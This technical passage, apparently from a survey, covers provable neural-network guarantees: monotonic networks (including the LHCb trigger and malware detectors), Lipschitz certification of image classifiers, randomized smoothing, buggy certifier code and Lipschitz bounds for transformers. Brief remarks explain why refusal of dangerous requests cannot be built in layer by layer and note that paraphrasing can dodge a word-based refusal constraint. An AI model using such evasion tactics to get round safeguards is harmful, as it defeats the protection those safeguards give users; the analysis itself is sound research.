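A later paper, *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (Nolte, Kitouni and Williams, 2023), explains the choice of norm. A Euclidean cap on g would also make f monotonic but would exclude useful functions. For f to be nearly flat in two chosen inputs at once, g needs a slope near −λ in both, which a Euclidean cap of λ doesn't allow. ReLU also excludes useful functions, because its slope is zero for negative inputs. With λ = 1, norm-capped ReLU networks can't even compute |x|. The paper therefore replaces ReLU with GroupSort, which sorts a layer's entries within small groups and passes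 small changes on at full size. With one way of capping the norms, these networks can approximate every monotonic function that has a suitable Lipschitz bound. Nolte and colleagues had only empirical evidence that this also holds for the capping method they used in training.

This network design was developed for LHCb, an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider that studies particles containing beauty quarks. The detector produces about 4 terabytes of data per second. A system called the trigger decides in real time which collisions to keep and permanently discards the rest. In *Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system*, Delaney, Schulte and colleagues describe the networks that look for beauty particles, which typically travel about a centimeter before decaying. The network for pairs of tracks has nine inputs and four hidden layers of 16, 32, 64 and 32 neurons,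 with λ = 1.75. Raising any one of four inputs can't lower its score. Three of these inputs measure momentum perpendicular to the beam, and the fourth measures how clearly the tracks miss the collision point.

The physicists wanted this because an extreme candidate, unlike anything in the training data, might be a sign of new physics. In a simplified two-input version of the task, an unconstrained network rejected candidates that had traveled unusually far. The software takes logarithms of some inputs and replaces extreme values with a maximum or minimum. Both steps preserve order, so the guarantee also holds for the raw measurements.

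Delaney and colleagues tested the trigger network on a type of simulated decay that they had left out of training. It kept more of the far-traveling particles than an unconstrained network of the same size, but it still kept a smaller share at the very largest distances than at shorter ones. The proof allows this because it covers only a rise in one of the four inputs while the others stay fixed. Distance traveled isn't one of the four, and particles that travel very far can look more like background in the other inputs. *Decorrelation of neural networks from particle lifetimes* (2026) reports that the average number of visible collisions per crossing of proton bunches rose from 1.1 in the collider's first two runs to 5.3 in Run 3, the run for which LHCb built these networks. Some of the resulting background is correlated with particle lifetime, so LHCb has needed further methods to keep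 the trigger from favoring some long lifetimes over others.

### What the proofs have in common

Each proof shows that every permitted layer has some property, and that chaining two functions with the property gives another function that has it. By induction, a network of any depth has it too. This property sometimes differs from the final guarantee. In MADE, it is that a neuron numbered m depends only on the first m inputs. In the LHCb design, it is a limit on how much each layer can stretch differences, and adding the linear term then guarantees monotonicity. Each proof uses only the constraint, not particular weight values, so it holds for every θ in the permitted set S, as the containment test requires.

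We call this the composition criterion. It is sufficient but not necessary, since the network with the weight −3 was still monotonic on part of its input space.

The properties also hold for all inputs, whatever the inputs mean, because order, straight lines, permutations and missing connections can be defined without saying what the numbers represent. The proof of monotonicity is the same whether x₁ is a person's income or a particle's momentum. This makes the proofs easy but limits what they guarantee. If no path leads from an applicant's sex to a loan score, changing that entry can't change the score, but the score may still depend on sex through the applicant's first name. A convolutional layer responds predictably when every pixel shifts, but a cat walking across a room doesn't shift every pixel, and it uncovers new background as it moves.

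Refusing dangerous requests doesn't fit this pattern. A hidden layer only turns one list of numbers into another, so refusal isn't a property that each layer can have and pass on. Danger also doesn't follow any simple order or symmetry in the input numbers. Changing one word can make a harmless question dangerous, and a dangerous question stays just as dangerous when translation changes nearly every word.

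One could give the network an extra input that measures danger and require that the refusal score never fall as this input rises. Nonnegative weights would guarantee that. But another system would have to compute the danger measure from the text, and the guarantee wouldn't cover that system's mistakes.

### When order has the right meaning

Monotonicity is useful in malware detection because an attacker can often disguise a malicious program by adding harmless material to it. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proposes using only features that an attacker can increase but not decrease, together with a monotonic classifier. For example, if the features record which text strings a file contains, adding strings can only raise them, so it can't lower the file's malware score. *More Is Never Less* (2026) describes a detector with this guarantee for any number of added strings.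 An attacker can still remove or rewrite incriminating parts, but *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) argues that defenders want to force attackers to remove malicious content.

The 2025 malware paper also proves that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotonic classifier applied to suitably processed features. Requiring monotonicity therefore doesn't rule out good detectors in principle, but suitable features are hard to find.

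The same approach works badly for chatbots. If the features recorded which words appear in a request, adding text could never lower the refusal score. A model that refused a question about picking locks would also have to refuse to proofread a crime novel that contained the question. Users could still easily get around the constraint by paraphrasing the question to avoid the suspicious words.

Monotonicity fits some physical systems better. In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) study systems in which a larger state now leads to a larger state later, such as some models of road traffic. They also assume that every state above an unsafe state is unsafe, as when a road network has too many cars on it. They prove that such a system is safe exactly when a monotonic barrier certificate exists. This is a function that is below a threshold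 on the starting states and above it on the unsafe ones, and that never rises above the threshold as the system evolves.

Alavi and colleagues train a monotonic network as this function. Both the network and the system preserve order, so checking a finite number of boundary points is enough. They certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000. The proof works because a state is already defined as unsafe when certain measured quantities are too high.

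### What the constraints cost

Nonnegative weights with ReLU exclude much more than non-monotonic functions. ReLU is convex, so these networks are always convex as well as monotonic. Mikulincer and Reichman (2022), in *Size and depth of monotone neural networks*, give √x on the interval from 0 to 1 as an increasing function that they can't approximate. The value of a convex function at ¼ is at most ¾ of its value at 0 plus ¼ of its value at 1. If a network stays within c of √x everywhere, then

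½ − c ≤ ¾c + ¼(1 + c)

so c is at least 1/8, whatever the network's size.

Even when a function is both increasing and convex, ReLU networks with nonnegative weights may not be able to approximate it closely. Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025) prove that they can't do so for max(x₁, x₂) in *On the depth of monotone ReLU neural networks and ICNNs*. In these networks, raising the inputs never lowers any of the slopes. But the slope of the maximum with respect to x₁ falls from 1 to 0 when the inputs rise from (0.5, 0.4) to (0.6, 0.9).

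A different activation or a different sign rule can avoid these limits. Mikulincer and Reichman proved that four layers are enough to approximate any continuous monotonic function on a bounded box if σ is a threshold, which outputs 1 for nonnegative numbers and 0 otherwise. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, keep ReLU but make every weight nonpositive. Two decreasing steps in a row make an increasing one, as in

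1 − ReLU(1 − x) = min(x, 1)

This function increases and then flattens, which a ReLU network with nonnegative weights can't do. Four-layer networks with nonpositive weights can provably approximate any monotonic function.

Universality results of this kind don't limit the number of neurons, which can be very large. Mikulincer and Reichman describe a monotonic function of d inputs that threshold networks with unrestricted weights can approximate using a number of neurons polynomial in d, but threshold networks with nonnegative weights need exponentially many to get within ½ of it.

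Input convex networks have a similar problem. They can approximate every convex function on a bounded region, but sometimes need more layers or neurons than an unrestricted network. In *Convexity in ReLU Neural Networks*, Gagneux, Massias and colleagues (2025) found a convex function that a ReLU network with two hidden layers of two neurons each can compute, but no input convex network of the same shape can. Bakaev and colleagues show that input convex networks need n − 1 hidden layers to compute the maximum of n numbers exactly, while unrestricted ReLU networks never need more than two.

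Other constraints can also exclude more than intended. *Structured Neural Networks for Density Estimation and Causal Inference* (2023) points out that MADE's random numbering can remove dependencies that exist in the data. If every hidden neuron received the number 1, no output could depend on any input except the first. Networks that respect the symmetries of graphs often can't distinguish certain graphs that really are different. In *On Universality of Deep Equivariant Networks*, Pacini, Petrache and colleagues (2025) prove that adding ordinary fully connected layers at the end lets an invariant network approximate every continuous function that uses only the distinctions the earlier layers can make. The added layers can't recover distinctions that the earlier ones have lost.

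The effect of guaranteeing monotonicity on performance varies. On a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, Nolte and colleagues reached 69.3% accuracy with 37 parameters. An earlier method, which trained a network and then certified that it was monotonic, reached 68.8% with 23,112 parameters. However, *More Is Never Less* cites an earlier malware detector, made of monotonic decision trees, whose detection rate fell by about 13%.

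### Can training find the property without the constraint?

Since built-in constraints can be costly, one might hope that a network would learn the property from examples that satisfy it. *Constraint Unlearnability in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) argues that this almost never works for exact equations. Its main example is a network whose outputs should add up to 1, as probabilities do. Softmax, a final step that makes the outputs positive and divides them by their total, guarantees this for all weights. The paper considers networks with no such step and makes several assumptions:

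- The activation function is real-analytic, which means that it equals a convergent power series near every point. This includes tanh and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, but not ReLU itself.
- The network has enough weights to fit the training data and one more arbitrary example, and training fits the data exactly.
- The set M of all weights that fit the data is connected, so it forms a single piece. This isn't always true.
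- The constraint is an analytic equation that the output must satisfy at each input separately, and at least some weights violate it.

The proof uses the fact that an analytic function on a connected set is zero either everywhere or only on a subset with no volume. Take an input outside the training data at which some weights violate the equation. Because the network can fit one more example, some weights in M fit the training data but violate the equation at this input. The error in the equation at this input is an analytic function of the weights, and it isn't zero on all of M, so it is zero only on a subset of M with no volume. Any weights in M that satisfy the equation for every input belong to this subset. Applying the same fact to the inputs shows that all other weights in M violate the equation at almost every input.

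The paper concludes that gradient descent from random starting weights almost surely ends at a network that violates the equation, but its argument for this is incomplete. It shows that after any finite number of steps, the weights have probability zero of satisfying the constraint exactly. But M has no volume in the whole parameter space, so the same argument gives probability zero of reaching M at all. For the limit of training, the paper relies on results that gradient descent avoids saddle points. Those results depend on saddle points being unstable, and the weights in question are minima.

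Initialization also matters. Suppose the output layer's weights start at zero and its biases sum to 1. If every target also sums to 1 and training minimizes squared error, the output errors on each example sum to zero. The updates therefore keep the sum of the outputs at exactly 1 for every input, even without softmax.

The theorem doesn't cover approximate satisfaction, and outputs that add up to 1.0001 may be good enough. It also doesn't cover inequalities, such as the requirement that an aircraft controller's score stay below 1,500. If a network satisfies an inequality by some margin, it will still satisfy it after small enough changes to its weights. The theorem doesn't cover monotonicity either, because monotonicity compares outputs at different inputs. If all of a smooth network's slopes are above some positive number throughout a bounded region of inputs, networks with slightly different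 weights are also monotonic there. The monotonic networks then occupy a positive volume of weight space, which training can reach, though a developer would still have to verify the trained network.

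## What does bounding each layer's norm guarantee about an image classifier?

Norm caps also meet the composition criterion. If one layer stretches distances by a factor of at most 2 and the next by at most 3, the two together stretch them by at most 6. A cap on every layer's spectral norm therefore limits the whole network's sensitivity, for every input and all weights under the cap. In an image classifier, this limit can help prove that small changes to a picture won't change the predicted class. The proof also needs the margin between the two highest scores, which the cap doesn't supply.

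### From layer norms to a certified radius

Suppose that two inputs x and x′ enter a layer with matrix W and bias b. The bias cancels in the difference, and the spectral norm limits what remains:

‖(Wx + b) − (Wx′ + b)‖ = ‖W(x − x′)‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · ‖x − x′‖

ReLU never increases distances, so the same limit holds after it. Applying this to all k layers in turn gives the product bound:

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖, where L = ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ ⋯ ‖W_k‖

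If the image changes by a distance of ε, the vector of scores moves by at most Lε. The gap between two scores then shrinks by at most √2 · Lε, which happens when the higher score falls and the lower one rises by equal amounts. The predicted class therefore can't change within a distance of

margin / (L√2)

This is the certified radius, which is 0.71 when the margin is 1 and L = 1. With the same margin and ten layers of norm 2, L is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 and the radius is 0.0007. That is smaller than the smallest possible change to an ordinary 8-bit image, since one brightness step in a single pixel is 1/255, or about 0.004.

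A large margin alone does not show that a classifier is stable. Multiplying the last layer by 10 multiplies both the margins and L by 10, so the certified radius stays the same. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on a photograph from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color images in ten classes. An ordinary network, ResNet-56, had a margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of 0.24.

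### Why the product can be far too large

The rescaled network from the discussion of path-norms, which computes (ReLU(x₁), ReLU(x₂)), has a product bound of 100, but its true Lipschitz constant is 1. Its weight matrices are diag(10, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 10). The first layer stretches only x₁ and the second stretches only x₂, so no change in the input is stretched by both. For a margin of 1, the product bound would certify a radius of 0.007, whereas the true constant would certify 0.71.

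Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz verification of neural networks through training*, describe two more reasons the product bound can be loose. One is that some neurons may never activate. For example, ReLU(−1000 · ReLU(1000x)) is zero for every x, but its product bound is a million. The other is that the product doesn't include biases. Suppose 100 hidden neurons compute ReLU(x + bᵢ), and the output alternately subtracts and adds them, starting with a subtraction. The product bound is 100 whatever the biases are. If the biases are 1, 2, 3 and so on, the neurons switch on one at a time and their slopes nearly cancel, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1. If the biases alternate between 1 and −1, only the subtracted neurons are active over a range of inputs, and the constant is 50.

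Computing the exact constant is intractable for large networks in general, so researchers look for better upper bounds. The best-known method is LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019. It uses the fact that ReLU's slope always lies between 0 and 1. If a neuron's input changes by Δu and its output by Δh, the two changes never have opposite signs and Δh is never the larger, so

Δh² ≤ Δu · Δh

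LipSDP multiplies each neuron's inequality by a nonnegative number and looks for the smallest L for which the sum of the results proves ‖Δf‖² ≤ L²‖Δx‖². This search is a semidefinite program, a kind of optimization problem that computers solve reliably, though slowly when the matrices are large.

For the network with product bound 100, the multipliers 0.02 and 200 work:

‖Δx‖² − ‖Δf‖² = (Δx₁ − 0.1Δh₁)² + (Δx₂ − 10Δh₂)² + 0.02(10Δx₁Δh₁ − Δh₁²) + 200(0.1Δx₂Δh₂ − Δh₂²)

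The first two terms are squares, and the last two are the neurons' inequalities. None can be negative, so L = 1, which is exact. This depends on giving each neuron its own multiplier. LipSDP-Layer, a version that takes less compute, uses one multiplier for a whole layer, and its best bound here is about 50.

LipSDP also ignores biases, so it can't prove a bound below 50 for either version of the 100-neuron network. It doesn't help with the inactive neuron either, because it lets each neuron's slope take any value from 0 to 1 regardless of the others. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls numerical global bounds on standard pretrained networks vacuous.

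### Training the network to suit the bound

Kuang and colleagues keep the simple product of spectral norms but train the network to make it smaller, by adding the product, multiplied by a small constant, to the training loss. Much of the looseness comes from matrices that stretch some directions far more than others, as in the example above, and training can often remove it without changing the function. They prove this for a simple case, a deep network without nonlinearities that has to reproduce its input. There, the product reaches its minimum of 1 exactly when every matrix stretches all directions equally. Each hidden neuron in their networks outputs both the sine and the cosine of its input, so the next layer's weights can absorb any bias.

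The method was tested on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using a network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons. The penalty reduced the product bound from 187 to 5.69, and the test error fell from 1.70% to 1.41%. A search for pairs of inputs with a steep change in output between them found a slope of 5.18, so the bound is at most 10% too high.

Even a tight Lipschitz constant can give weak certificates, because it measures the network's steepest slope anywhere in the input space, and the network may be much flatter around a typical digit. At a radius of 0.5, 31.6% of test images were misclassified or lacked a certificate, but an attack that searched for harmful changes produced errors on only 4.9%. A better attack might have found more errors.

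The same products of norms appear in bounds on how much worse a network does on new data than on its training data. One well-known bound, based on spectral norms and margins, grows with L divided by the margin and by the square root of the number of training examples. For ten layers of norm 2, a margin of 1 and 60,000 examples, that ratio is already 1,024/245, or about 4.2, and an error rate can't exceed 1. Kuang and colleagues trained a ReLU network with L = 6.37, which lowers the ratio to 0.026. But the bound also includes a factor for depth and width, which is about 83 for this network, so the result is about 2.2 even before accounting for the size of the inputs. Norm-based bounds have generally been vacuous for networks of practical size. They may still help explain why one network generalizes better than another, but they don't guarantee a useful error rate.

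### Holding every layer at norm 1

A penalty lowers L but doesn't fix its value in advance. Most work on certifiable classifiers instead aims for 1-Lipschitz layers, which never increase the distance between two inputs. Any stack of such layers is also 1-Lipschitz. Many designs use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. These matrices don't reduce sensitivity from layer to layer, so the product bound can be tight. Brau and colleagues distinguish three ways of enforcing the constraint during training.

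Adding a penalty such as ‖WᵀW − I‖² to the loss can push each matrix toward orthogonality (I is the identity matrix, and ‖·‖² here is the sum of the squared entries). Like elastic weight consolidation, the penalty doesn't rule out any weights, and it competes with the classification loss, so the matrices usually end up only close to orthogonal. If each of 32 layers has norm 1.01, the product is 1.37, and a certificate that assumes L = 1 is wrong. The developer can still measure the final norms and use their product instead.

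Parameterization excludes them by construction. Training adjusts an unrestricted matrix θ, and a fixed formula turns θ into the matrix W that the layer uses. One such formula is

W = exp(θ − θᵀ)

where exp is the matrix exponential. For a 2 × 2 matrix, θ − θᵀ has zeros on the diagonal and some number a and its negative off it, and the exponential is a rotation by the angle a. Whatever values training gives θ, the layer only rotates its input, so the constraint holds exactly. The exceptions are methods that approximate the formula. One divides W by an estimate of its norm, and another, for convolutional layers, cuts off the infinite series for the exponential after a few terms.

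The third approach keeps W orthogonal by changing the training step. An ordinary step would move W off the set of orthogonal matrices. The optimizer therefore discards the part of the step that points away from this set, then multiplies W by a small rotation, which keeps W orthogonal in exact arithmetic.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses this third approach for networks with up to 2 billion weights. Computing the exponential exactly at each step would be too slow, so for the smallest steps it replaces exp(A) with I + A + A²/2. A step small enough to use this formula can increase the norm by at most about 2 parts in 10 million. These errors could add up over many steps, so at the end of each epoch (one pass through the training data) the method replaces W with the nearest orthogonal matrix.

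Orthogonality also forced a change in the architecture. A convolution that applies a filter much smaller than the image to a single channel preserves all distances only if the filter has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the image and perhaps flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore has no convolutions. It shifts some channels by one position, leaves the rest in place, and uses orthogonal matrices to mix the channels before and after the shift.

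### Large margins and expressive power

A 1-Lipschitz network can still have tiny margins. If all of its weights are zero, every class has the same score and the certified radius is zero everywhere. So training also has to seek large margins. A simple loss for this purpose is

max(0, √2 · Lε − margin)

where the margin is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. The loss is zero once the image is correctly classified with a certified radius of at least ε. Another method, GloRo, adds an artificial class whose score is always √2 · Lε above the runner-up's. The prediction has a certificate at radius ε exactly when the artificial class doesn't win, so training the enlarged classifier to choose the correct class also trains it for certification.

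No training loss can make every certified radius large, because if two images of different classes are a distance d apart, their certified radii can't add up to more than d.

Whether a 1-Lipschitz network can represent a good classifier depends partly on its activation function. Norm-capped ReLU networks can't compute |x|, but norm-capped GroupSort networks can. Anil, Lucas and Grosse proved in 2019 that norm-capped GroupSort networks can approximate every function with a given Lipschitz bound. They measured distance by the largest change in any single input, and Brau and colleagues caution that the result doesn't automatically apply to Euclidean distance.

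Residual layers, which add a correction to their input, offer another solution. For example,

x − 2 · ReLU(x) = −|x|

has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, although ReLU alone is flat for negative inputs. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb proved in 2025 that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded set. Both theorems cover functions with a single output. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody knows whether they extend to several outputs, which a classifier with many classes has. The theorems also don't say whether training will find a good network.

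### Certified accuracy in practice

Hu and colleagues report the following results for LipNeXt, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. For some networks, they added images from a generative model to the training data. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered images. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network both classifies correctly and certifies at a stated radius. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger photographs, and Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of it.

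| Dataset | Weights | Artificial images | Clean accuracy | Certified, radius 0.14 | Radius 0.28 | Radius 0.42 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 512 million | yes | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% | – |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | no | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% | – |
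| ImageNet | 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – | – |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | no | 41.0% | – | – | – | 22.4% |

The two ImageNet networks have the same architecture but were trained for different radii. Training for a radius of 1 instead of 0.14 lowered clean accuracy by 16 percentage points, and the network could still certify only about half of the images it classified correctly.

Larger networks helped less than the table may suggest. An earlier design, BRONet, reached 40.7% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.14 with 86 million weights and artificial training images, half a point below the LipNeXt network with 2 billion weights. On CIFAR-10 without artificial images, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 million to 256 million weights raised clean accuracy to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.42 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small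 dataset. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy, so a lack of data may limit these networks more than a lack of expressive power.

### What a radius covers

The exact radius is 36/255, or about 0.14, which lets an attacker change one color value of one pixel by 36 of its 255 steps. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 such values, and spreading the same distance evenly over all of them changes each by only 0.65 of a step. A person would hardly notice most changes this small.

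Many changes that people consider trivial are much larger than the certified radius in Euclidean distance. Moving a white dot by one pixel on a black background changes two pixels from one extreme to the other. In a grayscale image, that is a distance of √2, ten times the certified radius. Rotating a photograph slightly or taking it in different light can also move it far outside the radius. Guarantees for other notions of distance would need caps on other norms. A norm cap that limits Euclidean distance gives only a weak guarantee against small changes to every pixel at once.

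The certificate guarantees that the prediction stays the same within the radius, whether or not it is correct. This covers every attack within that radius, including ones nobody has invented yet. The certificate is also useful when an attacker has already altered the image. If the altered image is certified at radius ε and the original is within ε of it, the alteration did not change the predicted class.

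### Randomized smoothing

Another way to get a Lipschitz bound leaves the weights unrestricted. Randomized smoothing adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the top class wins with probability at least p, where p is above one half, the answer can't change within a radius of

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

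A normally distributed value has probability p of being less than Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16.

This works because the distributions of noisy copies around two nearby images overlap heavily, so the class probabilities can't differ much between them. Brau and colleagues express this as a Lipschitz bound, in which each class probability, once transformed by Φ⁻¹, changes by at most 1/σ times the distance between the images. The bound holds for any base classifier, so in the containment test, S can be the whole of parameter space.

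The usefulness test is harder to pass. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows that networks trained only on clean images tend to change their answers under noise, which sharply reduces their certified accuracy. Developers therefore usually train the base classifier on noisy images, which can reduce its accuracy on clean images.

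Smoothing is also slow, because p has to be estimated by sampling. According to Lin and colleagues, this usually takes 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network for each image. Even if all 10,000 noisy copies get the same class, the largest radius that can be certified with 99.9% confidence is only about 3.2σ. With 100,000 copies, the limit rises to 3.8σ. The remaining 0.1% is the chance that the certificate is false. Hu and colleagues consider that risk unacceptable where security depends on the certificate, although many engineers would tolerate it.

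A Lipschitz network needs one run per image, and its certificate doesn't depend on chance. The difference in speed matters most for large outputs. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) certified networks that assign a class to every pixel of a street scene. Their method was about 600 times faster than smoothing, with comparable certificates, and took less than 0.1 seconds for a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image. But smoothing works with almost any architecture, while Lipschitz networks have to avoid or modify components such as attention, which has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs.

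### False certificates

The theorem behind the certified radius is simple, but a program that applies it can still be wrong. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found serious errors in the published code for GloRo. They trained an ordinary MNIST network, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last layer, which leaves the function unchanged by rescaling symmetry. But because of a bug, the code computed far too small a Lipschitz constant when a layer's weights were tiny. It counted 98.42% of the 10,000 test images as both correctly classified and certified at a radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found counterexamples for 8,682 of the certified images.

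A second bug gave a certificate at every radius to any input with equal scores for all classes. Such an input has a margin of zero, so it should never get a certificate. The third error was that rounding made the computed Lipschitz constant 0 for some networks with very small weights.

The algorithm itself also had a problem. GloRo estimates spectral norms by power iteration, which starts with a random vector v, repeatedly replaces it with WᵀWv, and measures how much W stretches the result. For W = diag(2, 1) and a starting vector of (1, 1), the successive estimates are 1.58, 1.96 and 1.997, approaching the true norm of 2. The estimate can never be too high, because the norm is the most that W can stretch any vector. With a starting vector of (0, 1), the estimate stays at 1 forever. Stopping early is unsafe because an estimate of L that is too low makes the certified radius too large.

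Tobler and colleagues instead use Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. It replaces the matrix W with WᵀW n times, takes the square root of the sum of the resulting matrix's squared entries, and then takes the square root n more times. For diag(2, 1), whose norm is 2, this gives 2.24, 2.03 and 2.001 for n = 0, 1 and 2. Every result is an upper bound, so stopping early makes the certificate more conservative but still valid.

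They wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language that checks a mathematical proof of the code's correctness, and used exact fractions to avoid rounding. On an MNIST network trained with GloRo's method, the certifier certified 95.74% of test images at a radius of 0.3, almost the same as the unverified code's 95.76%. However, it is limited in the size and type of network it can handle. On CIFAR-10, their network of 1,536 hidden neurons had a clean accuracy of 57.7% and a certified accuracy of 35.95% at radius 0.14, less than half of what the largest LipNeXt network achieved.

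Even this certifier assumes that the network computes with exact real numbers, but networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every result to a limited number of digits. Rounding can move an output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the network that actually runs isn't a Lipschitz function. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) found pairs of images that refute certificates from the verified program, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the standard radii, a search found no counterexample for any of the three networks in the original tests.

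An attacker who controls the weights can make the problem much worse. Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and chose output biases to cancel the effect. In exact arithmetic, the function barely changes and the Lipschitz bound doesn't change. But near one million, neighboring numbers in the usual 32-bit format are 0.0625 apart, so rounding destroys much of the fine detail in the scores. The network was still 98.33% accurate, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found another image within the radius that the network classified differently. The same attack on a CIFAR-10 network refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9% of those issued.

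Murray's solution keeps L for the exact network and separately bounds how far rounding can move the scores anywhere within the radius. The margin must cover both. This requirement rejected every certificate that the counterexamples had refuted, and it reduced certified accuracy only slightly on four of the five types of data. Certified accuracy fell more on CIFAR-10, but measuring the network's rounding errors at higher precision before deployment recovered most of the loss.

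## Why do norm bounds say so little about transformers?

The product bound works for image classifiers because a layer's weights alone limit how much the layer can stretch differences between inputs. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, contain a component whose weights alone set no such limit.

A language model first turns each token into a vector called an embedding. A transformer passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each made of two blocks. The feedforward block processes every token separately, like the networks in earlier sections. The self-attention block lets tokens exchange information. It multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another's key gives a score for that pair. Softmax turns a token's scores into positive shares that add up to 1, and the token's output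 is the average of all the tokens' values, weighted by these shares.

### Attention can stretch without limit

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that dot-product attention has no Lipschitz bound over all inputs, however small its weights are, unless they are zero. A small example shows why. Let each token be a single number and let all three weight matrices equal 1. The tokens are t, R and −R. When t = 0, all of the first token's scores are zero, so each token gets a share of one third and the output is 0. The slope of the output with respect to t at that point is

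2R²/3 + 1/3

This slope is 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100. With R = 100, raising t from 0 to 0.1 moves the output from 0 to almost 100, because the first token switches from averaging all three values to copying the second. With smaller weights, the slope gets just as steep at a larger R. If the query and key weights multiply to 0.01, it reaches 6,667 at R = 1,000. Attention therefore fails the composition criterion, because capping its weights doesn't limit its stretching, which leaves no bound to carry into the next layer.

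Limiting the size of the inputs does restore a bound. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that this restriction is minor because a model has finitely many possible inputs, so they are bounded anyway. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) proves that if all token vectors stay within a fixed distance R of zero, the Lipschitz constant grows no faster than the square root of the number of tokens. But the constant also depends on R, and in the example it grows with R². Deeper layers receive their inputs from earlier ones, so a proof also has to bound the size of every layer's output.

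Most transformers control the size of their vectors with layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. This step can stretch the distance between two vectors without limit. For example, it turns (0, 0.001) into (−1, 1) and (0.001, 0) into (1, −1), so the distance between them grows from 0.0014 to 2.8. Software usually adds a small constant ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) shows that the Lipschitz constant is then at most γ/√ε, where γ is the largest of the layer's learned scale factors. For γ = 1 and ε = 0.00001, this bound is 316. Multiplying it over 24 such steps gives 10⁶⁰, without counting the weight matrices.

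### Designs that restore a bound

Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with minus the squared distance between query and key. With this change, the tokens at 100 and −100 in the example are so far from 0 that they get almost no share, and the output stays close to t. The resulting bound holds for all inputs, but it grows slightly faster than the square root of the text's length. It also requires the same matrix for queries and keys, and *LipsFormer* (2023) notes that this makes the model perform worse.

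*LipsFormer* instead scores tokens by the angle between query and key, so their lengths hardly matter. It replaces layer normalization with a step that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide, and it changes the residual connections. In an ordinary transformer, each block adds its output to its input. Even if the block is 1-Lipschitz, the sum can double a difference, and 24 doublings make a factor of about 17 million. *LipsFormer* multiplies each block's output by a small number first. With N blocks, a multiplier of 1/N and a Lipschitz constant of at most κ per block, the whole stack has a bound of

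(1 + κ/N)ᴺ ≤ e^κ

This bound no longer grows with depth, but it is useful only when κ is small. It is 2.7 for κ = 1 and about 10⁴³ for κ = 100. The design doesn't limit the weight matrices during training, so κ can grow.

### Training with enforced caps

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) capped weight norms throughout training. They also removed layer normalization, divided attention scores by the query dimension d instead of the usual √d, and replaced each residual sum with a weighted average. In a model with 24 blocks, this average gives a weight of 1/24 to the block's output and 23/24 to its input. If every token vector has size at most 1 and every weight matrix has norm at most 1, no block increases the difference between two inputs.

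A matrix stretches different perpendicular directions by different factors, called singular values, and the largest of these is its spectral norm. Newhouse and colleagues compared seven ways of controlling a rescaled version of this norm:

- Weight decay shrinks the whole matrix slightly at every step.
- Spectral weight decay shrinks only the largest singular value.
- Spectral normalization scales down the whole matrix to meet the cap.
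- Stiefel projection pushes every singular value toward the same number, which makes the matrix nearly orthogonal up to scale.
- Spectral hammer sets the largest singular value to the cap. Others can exceed the cap in the same step, so it guarantees nothing.
- Spectral soft cap and spectral hard cap use polynomials to lower large singular values while hardly changing small ones.

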